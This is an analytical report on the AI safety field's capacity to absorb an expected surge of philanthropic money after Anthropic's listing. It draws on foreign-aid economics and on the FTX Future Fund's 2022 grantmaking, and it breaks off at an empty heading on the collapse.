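# Absorptive capacity of the AI safety field for a large funding surge

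## How much money is expected and how large the field is

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The technical work includes training models to do what their developers intend and testing them for dangerous abilities. The policy work concerns laws, standards and politics. AI companies fund a good deal of safety research and do it in-house. Much of the rest takes place in non-profit organizations that depend on donations, most of which come from a handful of very rich people.

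In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went public. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away a large part of what they own, and a number of them have long had ties to AI safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also plans to go public, and a non-profit foundation owns about a quarter of the company. People who run or fund AI safety organizations therefore expect far more money within a few years than they have ever had. Whether they could use it well depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is roughly the amount it can spend in a year before extra money stops achieving much. Estimating that capacity requires figures for the expected money and the size of the field, and both are less certain than they appear.

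### Four pools of money

The best-known pool is the 80% of their equity that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put the pledge at $112 billion, using the offering price of $83 a share. Its value varies widely with the share price. In March, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and ended that week at $88.30. At those prices, the pledge would be worth about $150 billion and $119 billion, respectively.

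The next pool is money from Anthropic's employees. The company matches their gifts, and roughly half the staff take part. The match for early hires was three to one, as Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), so an early employee's gift of $1 million in stock brought in another $3 million. Anthropic makes the match in Class N stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry no vote but otherwise have the same rights as ordinary shares, and they generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells to an outsider, so a charity loses no money by receiving them.

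Much of the staff money is in, or headed for, donor-advised funds (DAFs), which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later, with no deadline. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026), head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, started from an estimate of $20–40 billion in employee DAFs at a company valuation of $350 billion. Scaled to the May 2026 valuation of $900 billion, that would be $51–103 billion. Ransohoff settled on $60 billion to be conservative.

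The third pool is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced in October, to which the company would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. With 13.4 billion shares outstanding, that comes to about $56 billion at the offering price. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to traditional non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Safety research stays inside the company. The fund could still pay for outside safety work, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it will.

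EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that earlier pledges and the new fund together commit about 20% of its shares. The founders' $112 billion is about 10% of the company, and the fund is 5%. If staff gifts and matching make up the remaining 5% or so, they are worth about $56 billion, which is close to Ransohoff's guess for the staff pool.

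The largest pool is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. Ransohoff valued it at $220 billion, based on a company valuation of $850 billion. Olson's figure of $130 billion fits a company valuation of $500 billion and looks out of date. The four pools total about $450 billion, nearly all of it in shares of two companies.

### When it can move

Anthropic's staff can sell and donate their shares only in stages because of a lock-up, the usual agreement that restricts insiders from selling straight after a listing. MarketWatch reports from the prospectus that directors, officers and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches of 303 to 353 million shares are released on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion follow just after the company reports its annual results, and the rest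 are released in stages over the following year. Pollard says many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so even transfers into a DAF mostly have to wait.

Spring 2027 is therefore the earliest date for large gifts, and grants could come much later. A donor who moves shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF) in May has already received the tax deduction and is under no pressure to choose a recipient. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides DAFs to Anthropic's staff, expects this younger group to give faster. Nash has a commercial interest in DAFs, but average payout rates support this prediction. By Ransohoff's figures, DAFs pay out 20–25% of their assets a year, against 5–9% for foundations.

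The OpenAI Foundation is already paying out money, but slowly. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That minimum is less than half of one percent of its $220 billion stake.

### How much might reach AI safety

The most widely quoted forecast is Ransohoff's, which predates both the share sale and the Public Benefit Fund. It multiplies $370 billion of philanthropic assets (the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and staff) by a 10% annual payout to get $37 billion a year. If valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be around $100 billion. Alexander Berger has since spoken of roughly $40 billion a year. He runs Coefficient Giving (CG), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. TNW notes that his figure essentially reuses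 Ransohoff's model, so the two should count as one estimate.

That estimate covers what donors would like to spend on every cause, from malaria to biomedical research. Ransohoff says explicitly that the money will go unspent if donors do not find enough projects they believe in. The 10% payout rate also looks high for now. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of the assets in the model. If it kept spending $1 billion a year while all other donors paid out 10% of their assets, the total would be $16 billion instead of $37 billion.

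Nobody has a good figure for how much of the money will go to AI safety. One set of guesses that circulated among AI safety donors in 2026 breaks it down by type of shareholder. It assumes that founders own about 10% of Anthropic and that 17% of their stake will go to good safety work. Staff own 24% and have pledged 65% of that, and 14% of their total stake will be donated well. Outside investors own the remaining 66%. Philanthropists who care about AI safety hold 5% of that share and will spend 70% of their holdings well. The total, rounded down, is 7% of the company, or about $78 billion at the offering price. Whoever compiled the numbers called them quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them. The founder and staff estimates both imply that about a fifth of the pledged money will fund useful safety work.

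Some people in the field expect much less, because they think most holders of Anthropic shares are fairly optimistic that the world can get through the arrival of very powerful AI without slowing it down. They expect these donors to fund inoffensive research that AI companies were going to do anyway, little of which would reduce the danger. Transformer reported similar expectations that evaluators, alignment researchers and people proposing pragmatic governance would do well, while groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, would receive little. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic has stated publicly that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and its employees have given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who favor AI safety regulation. But that sum is tiny beside the pledges, so it is weak evidence.

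The disagreement matters for capacity because it affects which areas would receive the most money. If donors favor evaluation and alignment research, those areas have to absorb most of the surge, and some obvious recipients will refuse it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality.

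Giving away 5% of the founders' $112 billion each year, the low end of what foundations pay out, would come to $5.6 billion. If 10% to 30% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $0.56 billion to $1.68 billion a year. The 10–30% range is an assumption, chosen to bracket the one-fifth above. The calculation also assumes that the shares hold their offering price, that all seven founders keep their pledge in full, that the whole amount is available from the start, and that the remaining capital neither grows nor shrinks.

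The same range applied to other pools gives this:

| Pool | Value | Paid out per year | AI safety at 10% | AI safety at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | $112 billion | 5%, or $5.6 billion | $0.56 billion | $1.68 billion |
| Anthropic staff | $60 billion | 20%, or $12 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $1 billion, the 2026 plan | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
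| Total | $392 billion | $18.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.6 billion |

The staff's pool is about half the size of the founders', but at the usual payout rate for DAFs it would supply about twice as much money each year. That rate is an average over existing accounts, and no one knows whether it would hold for a few thousand people who all became rich in the same month. The table leaves out the Public Benefit Fund because its stated purposes are in other areas.

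Less money than expected could arrive if the AI companies lose value or donors don't keep their pledges. One respondent in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) thought the chance of an 80% fall in the companies' value within two years was 10% or higher. Some Anthropic founders have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, but it is not legally binding.

### The field today

Philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety non-profits in 2026, by one rough estimate from within the field, with $1.2 billion coming from CG and $400 million from everyone else. The CG figure is probably too high. Berger expects CG to give away $2 billion this year across all causes, and about half of that goes to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. This leaves about $1 billion for AI and everything else CG supports, including animal welfare. The estimate and Berger's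 figure may count different things, such as multi-year grants or other donors' money that CG directs. If they don't, CG will spend at most about $1 billion on AI, and the field's total will be at most about $1.4 billion.

Coefficient Giving (CG) supplies roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the field's funding, nearly all of it from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. CG has conceded this concentration and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Several smaller organizations, including Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, advise wealthy donors or pool their gifts.

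CG has already begun to spend in anticipation of the new wealth, most visibly outside AI. In July it described its larger gift to GiveWell's charities as a one-off surge, but by the end of November it had promised $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says CG made the commitments because it expects other donors to arrive soon, which makes money more useful now than later, and because charities need time to hire and plan before they can take much larger sums. Global health has an advantage in absorbing more money, since a bed-net campaign that works in one Nigerian state can move on to the next.

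A grantmaker usually stands between a donor and a research group, finding, investigating and recommending grants with a funder's money. Few people do this job for AI safety. The recipient's legal form also matters. Most US charities are 501(c)(3) organizations, which can receive tax-deductible gifts but face legal limits on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. Donors have already qualified for a deduction on money in a donor-advised fund (DAF), so that money is far easier to send to a 501(c)(3) than to a 501(c)(4).

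Headcount is harder to estimate than spending. Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance and other non-technical work, and the field has grown since. At an assumed full cost of $400,000 per person, an extra $1 billion a year would pay for 2,500 more people, more than twice that count. $1 billion would also cover 27 grants the size of the $36.6 million that CG gave in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

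Adding the table's $1.9 to $5.6 billion to current spending of $1.6 billion would slightly more than double the field's budget at the low end and more than quadruple it at the high end. Philanthropic spending on AI safety has already been growing quickly, recently by about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, $1.6 billion becomes $4.1 billion in two years, so the low end of the new money would only continue the field's recent growth.

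The $1.6 billion estimate comes with a bolder one, that funding AI safety non-profits until superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. This assumes that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while invested money doubles annually. Each year therefore costs 1.6/2, or 0.8, times as much in today's money as the year before, and the total is 1.5 ÷ ln(2/1.6), or about $6.7 billion.

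This estimate depends mostly on the doubling. With returns of 20% a year, five years of the same growth would cost about $14.5 billion, and each further year would add to the total. That is still a small part of the $78 billion guessed above for good safety work. The growth itself is a harder assumption than the funding, because by the fifth year the field would need enough people and projects to spend nearly $10 billion annually.

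## What absorptive capacity means and how to tell which limit binds

A budget of nearly $10 billion a year would test the field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount it can spend per year before an extra dollar achieves less than a stated minimum. That amount is higher for a funder who accepts weaker projects. It is also higher two years later if organizations have hired and trained people.

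### Where the term comes from

Business scholars mostly take the phrase "absorptive capacity" from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), where it means a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. Cohen and Levinthal thought this ability depended largely on what the firm already knew about the subject.

Prior knowledge seems to matter for donors' money too. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd noted that biosecurity already had a professional community, which made it easier to turn donations into progress. AI safety had no such community, so money took longer to put to use.

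Economists who study foreign aid were using the term "absorptive capacity" decades before Cohen and Levinthal, and their meaning is closer to what AI safety funders need. In the 1950s, the term was used to argue for more aid. Planners estimated how much capital a poor country could use productively, and donors were supposed to supply that amount. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) recounts how, by the 2000s, people were using the term to warn about waste. The paper found that they applied it to four different problems: slow payment of money already promised, economic instability and lost competitiveness, falling returns, and damage to the recipient's institutions.

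In *Absorptive Capacity*, Clemens and Radelet (2003) define a country's absorptive capacity as the amount of aid at which the return on additional aid falls to a minimum acceptable level. This definition carries over best to AI safety. A country reaches its absorptive capacity well before the saturation point, where additional aid achieves nothing. Most of the studies Clemens and Radelet reviewed imply that saturation occurs when aid is between 15% and 45% of GDP, a range they considered broadly indicative at best.

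One of those studies shows how much the minimum matters. It estimated the effect of aid on a country's growth rate as 0.314*A* − 0.008*A*², where *A* is aid as a percentage of GDP. Each extra point of aid adds 0.314 − 0.016*A* points of growth, which reaches zero when *A* is 19.6. A donor who wants at least 0.1 points of growth from each extra point of aid should stop at 13.4% of GDP, and one who wants at least 0.2 should stop at 7.1%. Halving the minimum nearly doubles the country's capacity, so an estimate of AI safety's capacity means little unless it comes with a minimum.

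### Room for more funding and funding overhangs

"Room for more funding" describes a single organization. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* defines a charity's gap as the amount it says it could use productively over three years, minus the money it has or is likely to get. The sum of these gaps is not the capacity of a field. It would be too high if, for example, ten AI safety groups each had room for another $5 million but all planned to spend it on the same few senior researchers. It could also be too low, because it leaves out organizations that don't exist yet.

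A "funding overhang" is money that donors have committed but that the available people and projects cannot yet use. Todd did much to popularize the phrase, then dropped it within months. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Todd (2022) objected that the phrase implies there is a correct amount of funding, whereas more money always helps, but with diminishing returns. He preferred to ask whether the funding bar had gone up or down. The funding bar is the lowest expected good per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant.

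### The argument that people and ideas will run short first

The case for expecting trouble from a surge of money has three premises:

1. Money for AI safety will multiply within a few years.
2. The people and ideas that turn money into results will grow more slowly.
3. No outlet can take very large sums and use them well without those people and ideas.

If all three hold, the extra money will sit unspent, push up prices or pay for weaker work.

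On the first premise, the scenario model *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) estimates about $6.84 billion a year for AI safety strictly defined, somewhat above the $1.9–5.6 billion range worked out earlier. The paper stresses that agreement about donors' wealth does not mean agreement about usable funding. Replacing a more cautious $10.9 billion for Anthropic's staff with Ransohoff's $60 billion raises the model's total assets to $359.8 billion, close to Ransohoff's own total, but does not confirm the yearly figure.

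The second premise fits recent experience. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year, compared with about 60% for philanthropic spending, but nobody has a comparable count of ideas.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and how strong that premise is depends on how well money can replace people. Roodman (2006), in *Aid Project Proliferation and Absorptive Capacity*, modeled aid projects as needing two inputs, the donor's money and a resource that the recipient must supply. Todd described effective altruism similarly in 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, with impact depending on people and funding, and ideas determining how efficiently the two produce results.

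If AI safety needed money and people in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, an extra dollar would achieve nothing once the people ran out. If instead output were proportional to *M*^0.3 × *P*^0.7, where *M* is money and *P* is people, doubling the money with the same people would raise output by 23%, and the next dollar would achieve 62% of what it did before. A funder willing to accept half of today's return on an extra dollar could increase spending 2.7-fold, from $1.6 billion to about $4.3 billion a year, without recruiting anyone. The exponents are made up, but the disagreement about capacity is mainly over which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

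Some kinds of spending also need few of the field's own people. Clemens and Radelet point out that aid spent on imports strains a poor country's economy less than aid spent on local goods and workers. For AI safety, computing power and advertising are something like imports, because large outside industries sell them and a small team can buy a great deal. AI systems that do research themselves might further reduce the need for the field's own people.

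### Capacity grows, but how fast?

Money can build capacity as well as use it up. Clemens and Radelet observe that a country short of refrigerated warehouses for medicines or of health specialists can use aid to build the warehouses and train the specialists, though the training takes longer. Haider (2018), in *Aid absorption*, cites cases where fairly simple training for officials raised capacity by as much as 100% in two to three years.

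Increasing funding too fast does harm, though the evidence points to a milder effect than the warnings suggest. One study that Haider reviews found that projects were less likely to succeed if they began while public investment was rising rapidly, but the effect was fairly small. The usual advice is to increase aid gradually, which is awkward for donors who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years.

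If McAleese's September 2025 figure of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) grew by 21% a year, it would reach about 1,400 by December 2026. At an assumed $250,000 each, those people would cost about $350 million a year. Spending $3 billion in a year at the same cost per person would take 12,000 people. Growing from 1,400 to 12,000 would take ln(12,000/1,400) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth rate.

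| Growth in headcount per year | Years to 12,000 people, at $250,000 each | Years to 7,500 people, at $400,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 25% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The 40% row uses the average annual growth implied by McAleese's totals of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Doubling every year would get the field to $3 billion in about three years, but half of its workers would always have joined within the past year. At 25% growth, a fifth of workers would be that new.

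The right-hand column looks more encouraging than it should. If the cost per person is higher because the same people are paid more, the wait is shorter only on paper.

The starting point is also a problem, because philanthropists already spend about $1.6 billion a year on the field, more than four times the $350 million payroll. The gap is partly due to a headcount that is too low. Readers of McAleese's count pointed out that it misses academics and others who work on safety without using the label, although it also includes some staff at broad research institutes who work on other things. Grants also pay for computing, events and training, and some cover several years. But the payroll includes people donors don't need to pay, since at least a fifth of those on McAleese's list work for AI companies or governments. The calculation is therefore a fair guide to how long hiring takes, but it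 doesn't reliably show how much the field can spend.

### Signs of a shortage, and how they mislead

The binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if there were more of it now. People can't observe it directly, so they infer it from rejected applications, vacancies and unspent budgets, all of which can have more than one explanation.

Rejected applications are weak evidence that money is short, because a funder may reject most of what it receives and still fund every reasonable project. GiveWell asks charities that make grants whether they can show *strong* proposals that they turned down or underfunded for lack of money. The Against Malaria Foundation answered well, sharing both approved and rejected proposals for GiveWell to compare.

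A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (CG) has described AI safety proposals that looked good enough to fund but were rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. To the applicant, this looks the same as a shortage of money. According to Clemens and Radelet, aid donors have made the opposite mistake by blaming slow projects on the recipient's limited capacity when the donors' own procedures were causing the delay.

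Unfilled posts may mean that there is a shortage of people or only that the pay is too low. There can also be a shortage when few posts are vacant. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior staff and were therefore extremely selective in hiring. Such organizations may advertise hardly any jobs.

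A field can have many applicants and still be short of people. In 2021, Todd estimated that effective altruism's top causes had about 240 openings a year in supporting roles, for perhaps 1,000 early-career people who wanted one. He still thought people were the main shortage, because the movement had too few leaders to create more of those jobs.

Todd also estimated the shortage in dollars. For him to value a new donor as much as an additional well-suited grantmaker, founder or research leader, the donor would typically have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. These estimates come closer than vacancy counts to measuring which constraint binds, but the trades are hypothetical. An organization that really valued a recruit at $3 million a year could offer much of that as salary. If it doesn't, either the right person can't be hired at any salary or the stated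 value is too high.

Unspent money is the crudest sign of limited absorptive capacity, because donors may hold money back for other reasons. For aid, Haider describes a basic measure that divides what a country spent by what donors offered. In 2021, effective altruism was giving away only about 1% of its committed funds a year, which by a similar measure suggested a severe shortage of things to fund. But CG had deliberately held its grants steady for several years after 2017 to evaluate its work and hire staff. Much of the other money was in shares that were hard to sell, as Anthropic employees' shares are now. Donors may also be waiting because they expect their investments to grow.

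A fully spent budget can be just as misleading. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney quote a finding that aid donors have a strong bias towards paying out committed funds regardless of how the recipient performs. Roodman's model includes this kind of incentive as private rewards for moving money, which range from kickbacks to promotion.

A shortage of ideas is the hardest limit to identify, because a shortage of founders can also leave funders with few good proposals. One test is whether grantmakers can name projects they would fund immediately if a competent team were available. If they can, the field needs people more than ideas. Otherwise, it may need ideas, or its grantmakers may be too busy to think of any.

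### How the verdict has changed

In 2015 Todd argued that money for effective altruism had outgrown the supply of people, particularly in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety. In the following years, people often called the field "talent-constrained". Todd began to doubt this around 2019, when no new donor on the scale of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had appeared and the number of people seemed to be catching up.

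By July 2021 he thought money had probably outgrown the movement's membership again, though he called all his figures extremely rough. 80,000 Hours estimated that committed funds had grown 37% a year since 2015, to about $46 billion, while membership had recently grown 10–20% a year. About $16.5 billion of the total belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

Todd illustrated the overhang with numbers he called semi-made-up. He assumed donors would employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each and could spend 2% of their fortune a year forever. In 2015, $10 billion would have yielded $200 million a year and salaries in a movement of 2,500 members would have cost $75 million, leaving an overhang of $125 million a year. In 2021, $50 billion would have yielded $1 billion and salaries in a movement of 7,500 members would have cost $225 million, leaving $775 million.

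Todd had warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. It collapsed entirely in November 2022, after a brief surge of grants from its founders' Future Fund. Without FTX's $16.5 billion, Todd's calculation still gives an overhang of $445 million a year. Yet many applicants found money scarce in 2023 and 2024. Their funding depends on how much donors decide to spend, which can be less than the calculation's estimate of what donors could afford.

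The surge had also drawn more people into the field, and they were now competing for roughly as much money as there had been before it. By one estimate, funding for effective altruism's own infrastructure, even excluding FTX, fell from $193 million in 2022 to $117 million in 2023. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, later stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds can suffer. But CG, the largest funder, acknowledged in its review of 2024 that it had been too slow to increase its spending on technical safety, partly because it struggled to make senior hires.

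Throughout this period, the number of people working on AI safety kept rising. The verdict changed mainly because a few fortunes grew or collapsed, and in 2026 the prospect of Anthropic's money reversed it again. Many people in the field now say it lacks talent, especially grantmakers. Some argue that even a thousand times as many grantmakers could not spend the coming money well, because the talent and ideas to use it don't exist. Others disagree with the whole diagnosis. Advocates of political work say research groups have plenty of money while lobbying groups are still desperate for it. At least one analyst who expects more than $100 billion for AI safety thinks the field is spending too little even now.

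## The FTX Future Fund's spending in 2022

The best-documented surge of money into AI safety came from the founders of FTX. Their Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and closed on November 11 that year. Its staff tried several ways of giving money away quickly and published figures for each. AI safety was one of about ten causes the fund supported, alongside pandemic prevention and the growth of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.

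The FTX Future Fund's staff planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle manage $1 billion, according to *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). They particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. The team was very small. Five people signed its last public statement, and one of them had joined partway through the year.

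### Where the money went

The Future Fund made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Its open call ran for three weeks from February 28 and drew more than 1,700 applications. Through regranting, the Fund gave chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. It tested this with 21 people, then expanded it in early April to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The staff also funded projects they had come across themselves.

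| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $391,000 | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 76, worth $20 million |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

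More than half the money went to the 25 staff-led grants. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs conferences and supports student groups), and a $10 million investment in the vaccine company HelixNano. Longview was to use its $15 million to make its own grants, so the Fund had committed that money before anyone had chosen the projects it would pay for.

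The Fund had a reputation for speed and passed its $100 million minimum within four months, but only $58 million of that came through its two experimental channels. The rest came from ordinary grantmaking by experienced people. Staff had expected the best recipients of these ordinary grants to find money elsewhere anyway, and had not expected this channel to grow massively. They still thought so in June.

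AI received only 15% of the money. Most of the AI grants came from regrantors, and many were small. They included more than 20 awards of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research, primarily in AI safety.

### How a small team moved so fast

The Fund saved time by asking applicants for less information and by relying on other people's judgment. Open-call applicants filled in an easy form, and most got a decision within roughly two weeks. About 12% waited longer because their proposals were complex, late, expensive or in a field the staff didn't know well. Rejected applicants got no feedback.

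Regrants were even faster. The staff approved regrantors' recommendations by default, screening them mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community. They usually answered within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student considering an offer from a law firm. The Fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach went into biosecurity policy instead.

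The small headcount understates how many people worked on the grants, though. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, wrote that two people had read every application to the open call, and that two or more further experts had reviewed most of those that won funding. The Fund also consulted over a dozen outside advisers and got a lot of help from staff at Coefficient Giving (CG). Counting the regrantors and more than 50 people who could recommend grants but had no budget of their own, well over 150 people did some of the work. One new donor can draw on outside assessors in this way, but several arriving at once would be asking the same people for help.

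The Fund paid regrantors partly for the volume of their grants and partly for quality, including whether the Fund later backed projects they had seeded. Economists of foreign aid worry about this sort of volume incentive, but here it doesn't seem to have caused a rush to spend. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, and the program had used less than a third of the $100 million or more set aside for it. A few very active regrantors spent their whole budgets and received more.

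### What the staff learned, and what they never found out

The staff liked regranting best of their funding channels. Beckstead and colleagues reported that most regrants went to opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and that each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor.

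The open call disappointed the Future Fund's staff. They had hoped that technology founders sympathetic to their aims would propose new projects, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in the relevant areas or already in effective altruism. They had also asked for projects that could start small and grow enormously, but some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. The staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call.

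The reviewers' scores are better evidence than these impressions. Initial reviewers thought about 340 applications (20%) deserved fairly close consideration. The Fund supported about 60 of those (18%) and turned down the other 280. It was prepared to spend up to $1 billion, so it must have rejected them for reasons other than a lack of money. Some presumably looked worse on a second reading, and others may have needed more time than staff could spare. Either way, this supports the claim that once money is plentiful, something else starts to limit spending.

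The open call is weaker evidence that founders are scarce, because its short deadline may have kept out the people the Fund hoped to find. A commenter on the update, writing as Locke_USA, asked whether three weeks was long enough for outsiders with full-time jobs to work out a fundable idea. Another, Minh Nguyen, followed both effective altruism and cryptocurrency but didn't hear of the Fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

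A competition for project ideas had a similar result. The Future Fund received close to 1,000 entries, about twice what it expected. The staff picked six winning ideas, including two for organizations that would supply data to alignment researchers, but considered none exceptional enough to earn more than the standard $5,000 prize. They were already familiar with most of the ideas they liked. This is some evidence that good ideas were scarce, but a short entry on a web forum takes little effort, and a person with a really valuable idea might prefer to apply for a grant.

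Spending seems to have slowed after June. *Fortune* (2022) reported that the Fund had awarded $160 million by September 1, $28 million more than in the June update. The staff already had about $25 million of likely grants in June, so they may have found little else to fund over the summer. The two totals may not be comparable, because the June one includes investments and *Fortune* mentions only grants. If they are comparable, the pace fell from about $33 million a month to about $14 million.

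These figures don't show whether the grants were any good. The staff had a favorable opinion of regranting, but the projects were only a few weeks or months old, and the staff said it was too early to judge most of the results. They planned a systematic review from October, but resigned in November without having published one. Parker Whitfill, another commenter, had suggested two ways to evaluate the grants properly. The Fund could compare projects that had just won funding with those that had just missed it, or use the fact that it had chosen some participants in the regranting program partly at random. Both methods required someone to assess the projects a few years later, including the rejected ones. A proposal for evaluating past grants won one of the $1,000 honorable mentions in the ideas competition.

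### The argument over free spending

By spring 2022, the new money was making many people in effective altruism uneasy. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* was written by someone who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal even to consider applying for a salary five times as large.

Rosenfeld (2022) argued in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* that free flights, dinners and retreats for students looked wasteful and self-serving, and had put off at least one student who might otherwise have become more involved. Rosenfeld also argued that the spending made it harder for people to think clearly about effective altruism's priorities. Several student organizers Rosenfeld had talked to were not convinced of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a leading moral priority,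 but went where the money was. Even so, Rosenfeld believed most of the spending was worthwhile. Others worried more about people who would join only for the money.

Some replies argued that frugality could also look bad. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had found the movement's earlier reluctance to spend more off-putting, because it suggested that members cared more about seeming altruistic than about getting results. Ben West, who was hiring at the time, said candidates more often asked him why such important work didn't pay better than told him it paid too much. Benjamin Todd granted that frugality had been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism but no longer worked as one, and he wanted to replace it with others, such as giving away 10% of one's income. These replies address how spending looks but do much less to answer the point about judgment, which is more serious for a field whose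 results are so hard to measure.

In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) worried about both spending money badly and failing to do valuable things for lack of ambition. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, was also one of the five people on the Fund's team. He thought the second mistake was harder to notice and might be more likely. His reasoning started from the size of the fortunes. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, was worth an estimated $24 billion. If the Fund gave away $300 million that year, that would still be $1.2 billion less than a 5% annual return on the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang. MacAskill concluded that donors should give more weight to whether a project could grow, even at some loss of effectiveness per dollar, and should more often try things out instead of studying them at length.

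He warned that the total could shrink a great deal, "especially if FTX crashes", but argued that building the capacity to spend large sums was worthwhile as an option, since the movement could always decide not to use it. This was the weakest part of the argument, because much of that capacity consisted of people who had to leave jobs or begin degrees, and they would be worse off if the money never came.

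Beckstead answered the suspicion that the Fund was careless by describing its checks. A staff member or regrantor recommended each grant, another person screened it for warning signs, experts reviewed it where relevant, another staff member endorsed it and someone else gave independent approval. He added that the Fund had not done much community-building and was not the main funder of the spending people were complaining about. Seven weeks later, the June update showed that effective altruism was the Fund's largest category, with $34 million. Some of those grants may have come after Beckstead wrote, and the category may cover more than community-building, but it was reasonable for critics to look at the Fund's spending.

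The Fund's small team did not give applicants feedback, and people disagreed about whether it could have. Ferenc Huszár doubted that the Fund could judge thousands of proposals well in two weeks if it found commenting on them impossible. Robert Wiblin thought that proper feedback would take so much staff time that an applicant's chance of a grant might fall by 30% or 50%. The commenter Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, replied that choosing a reason from a prepared list would take far less time. Wiblin accepted that a list would probably be fine.

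Peter Wildeford asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the Fund's name, since a scandal at the company could harm the movement, but nobody answered him until November.

### The collapse

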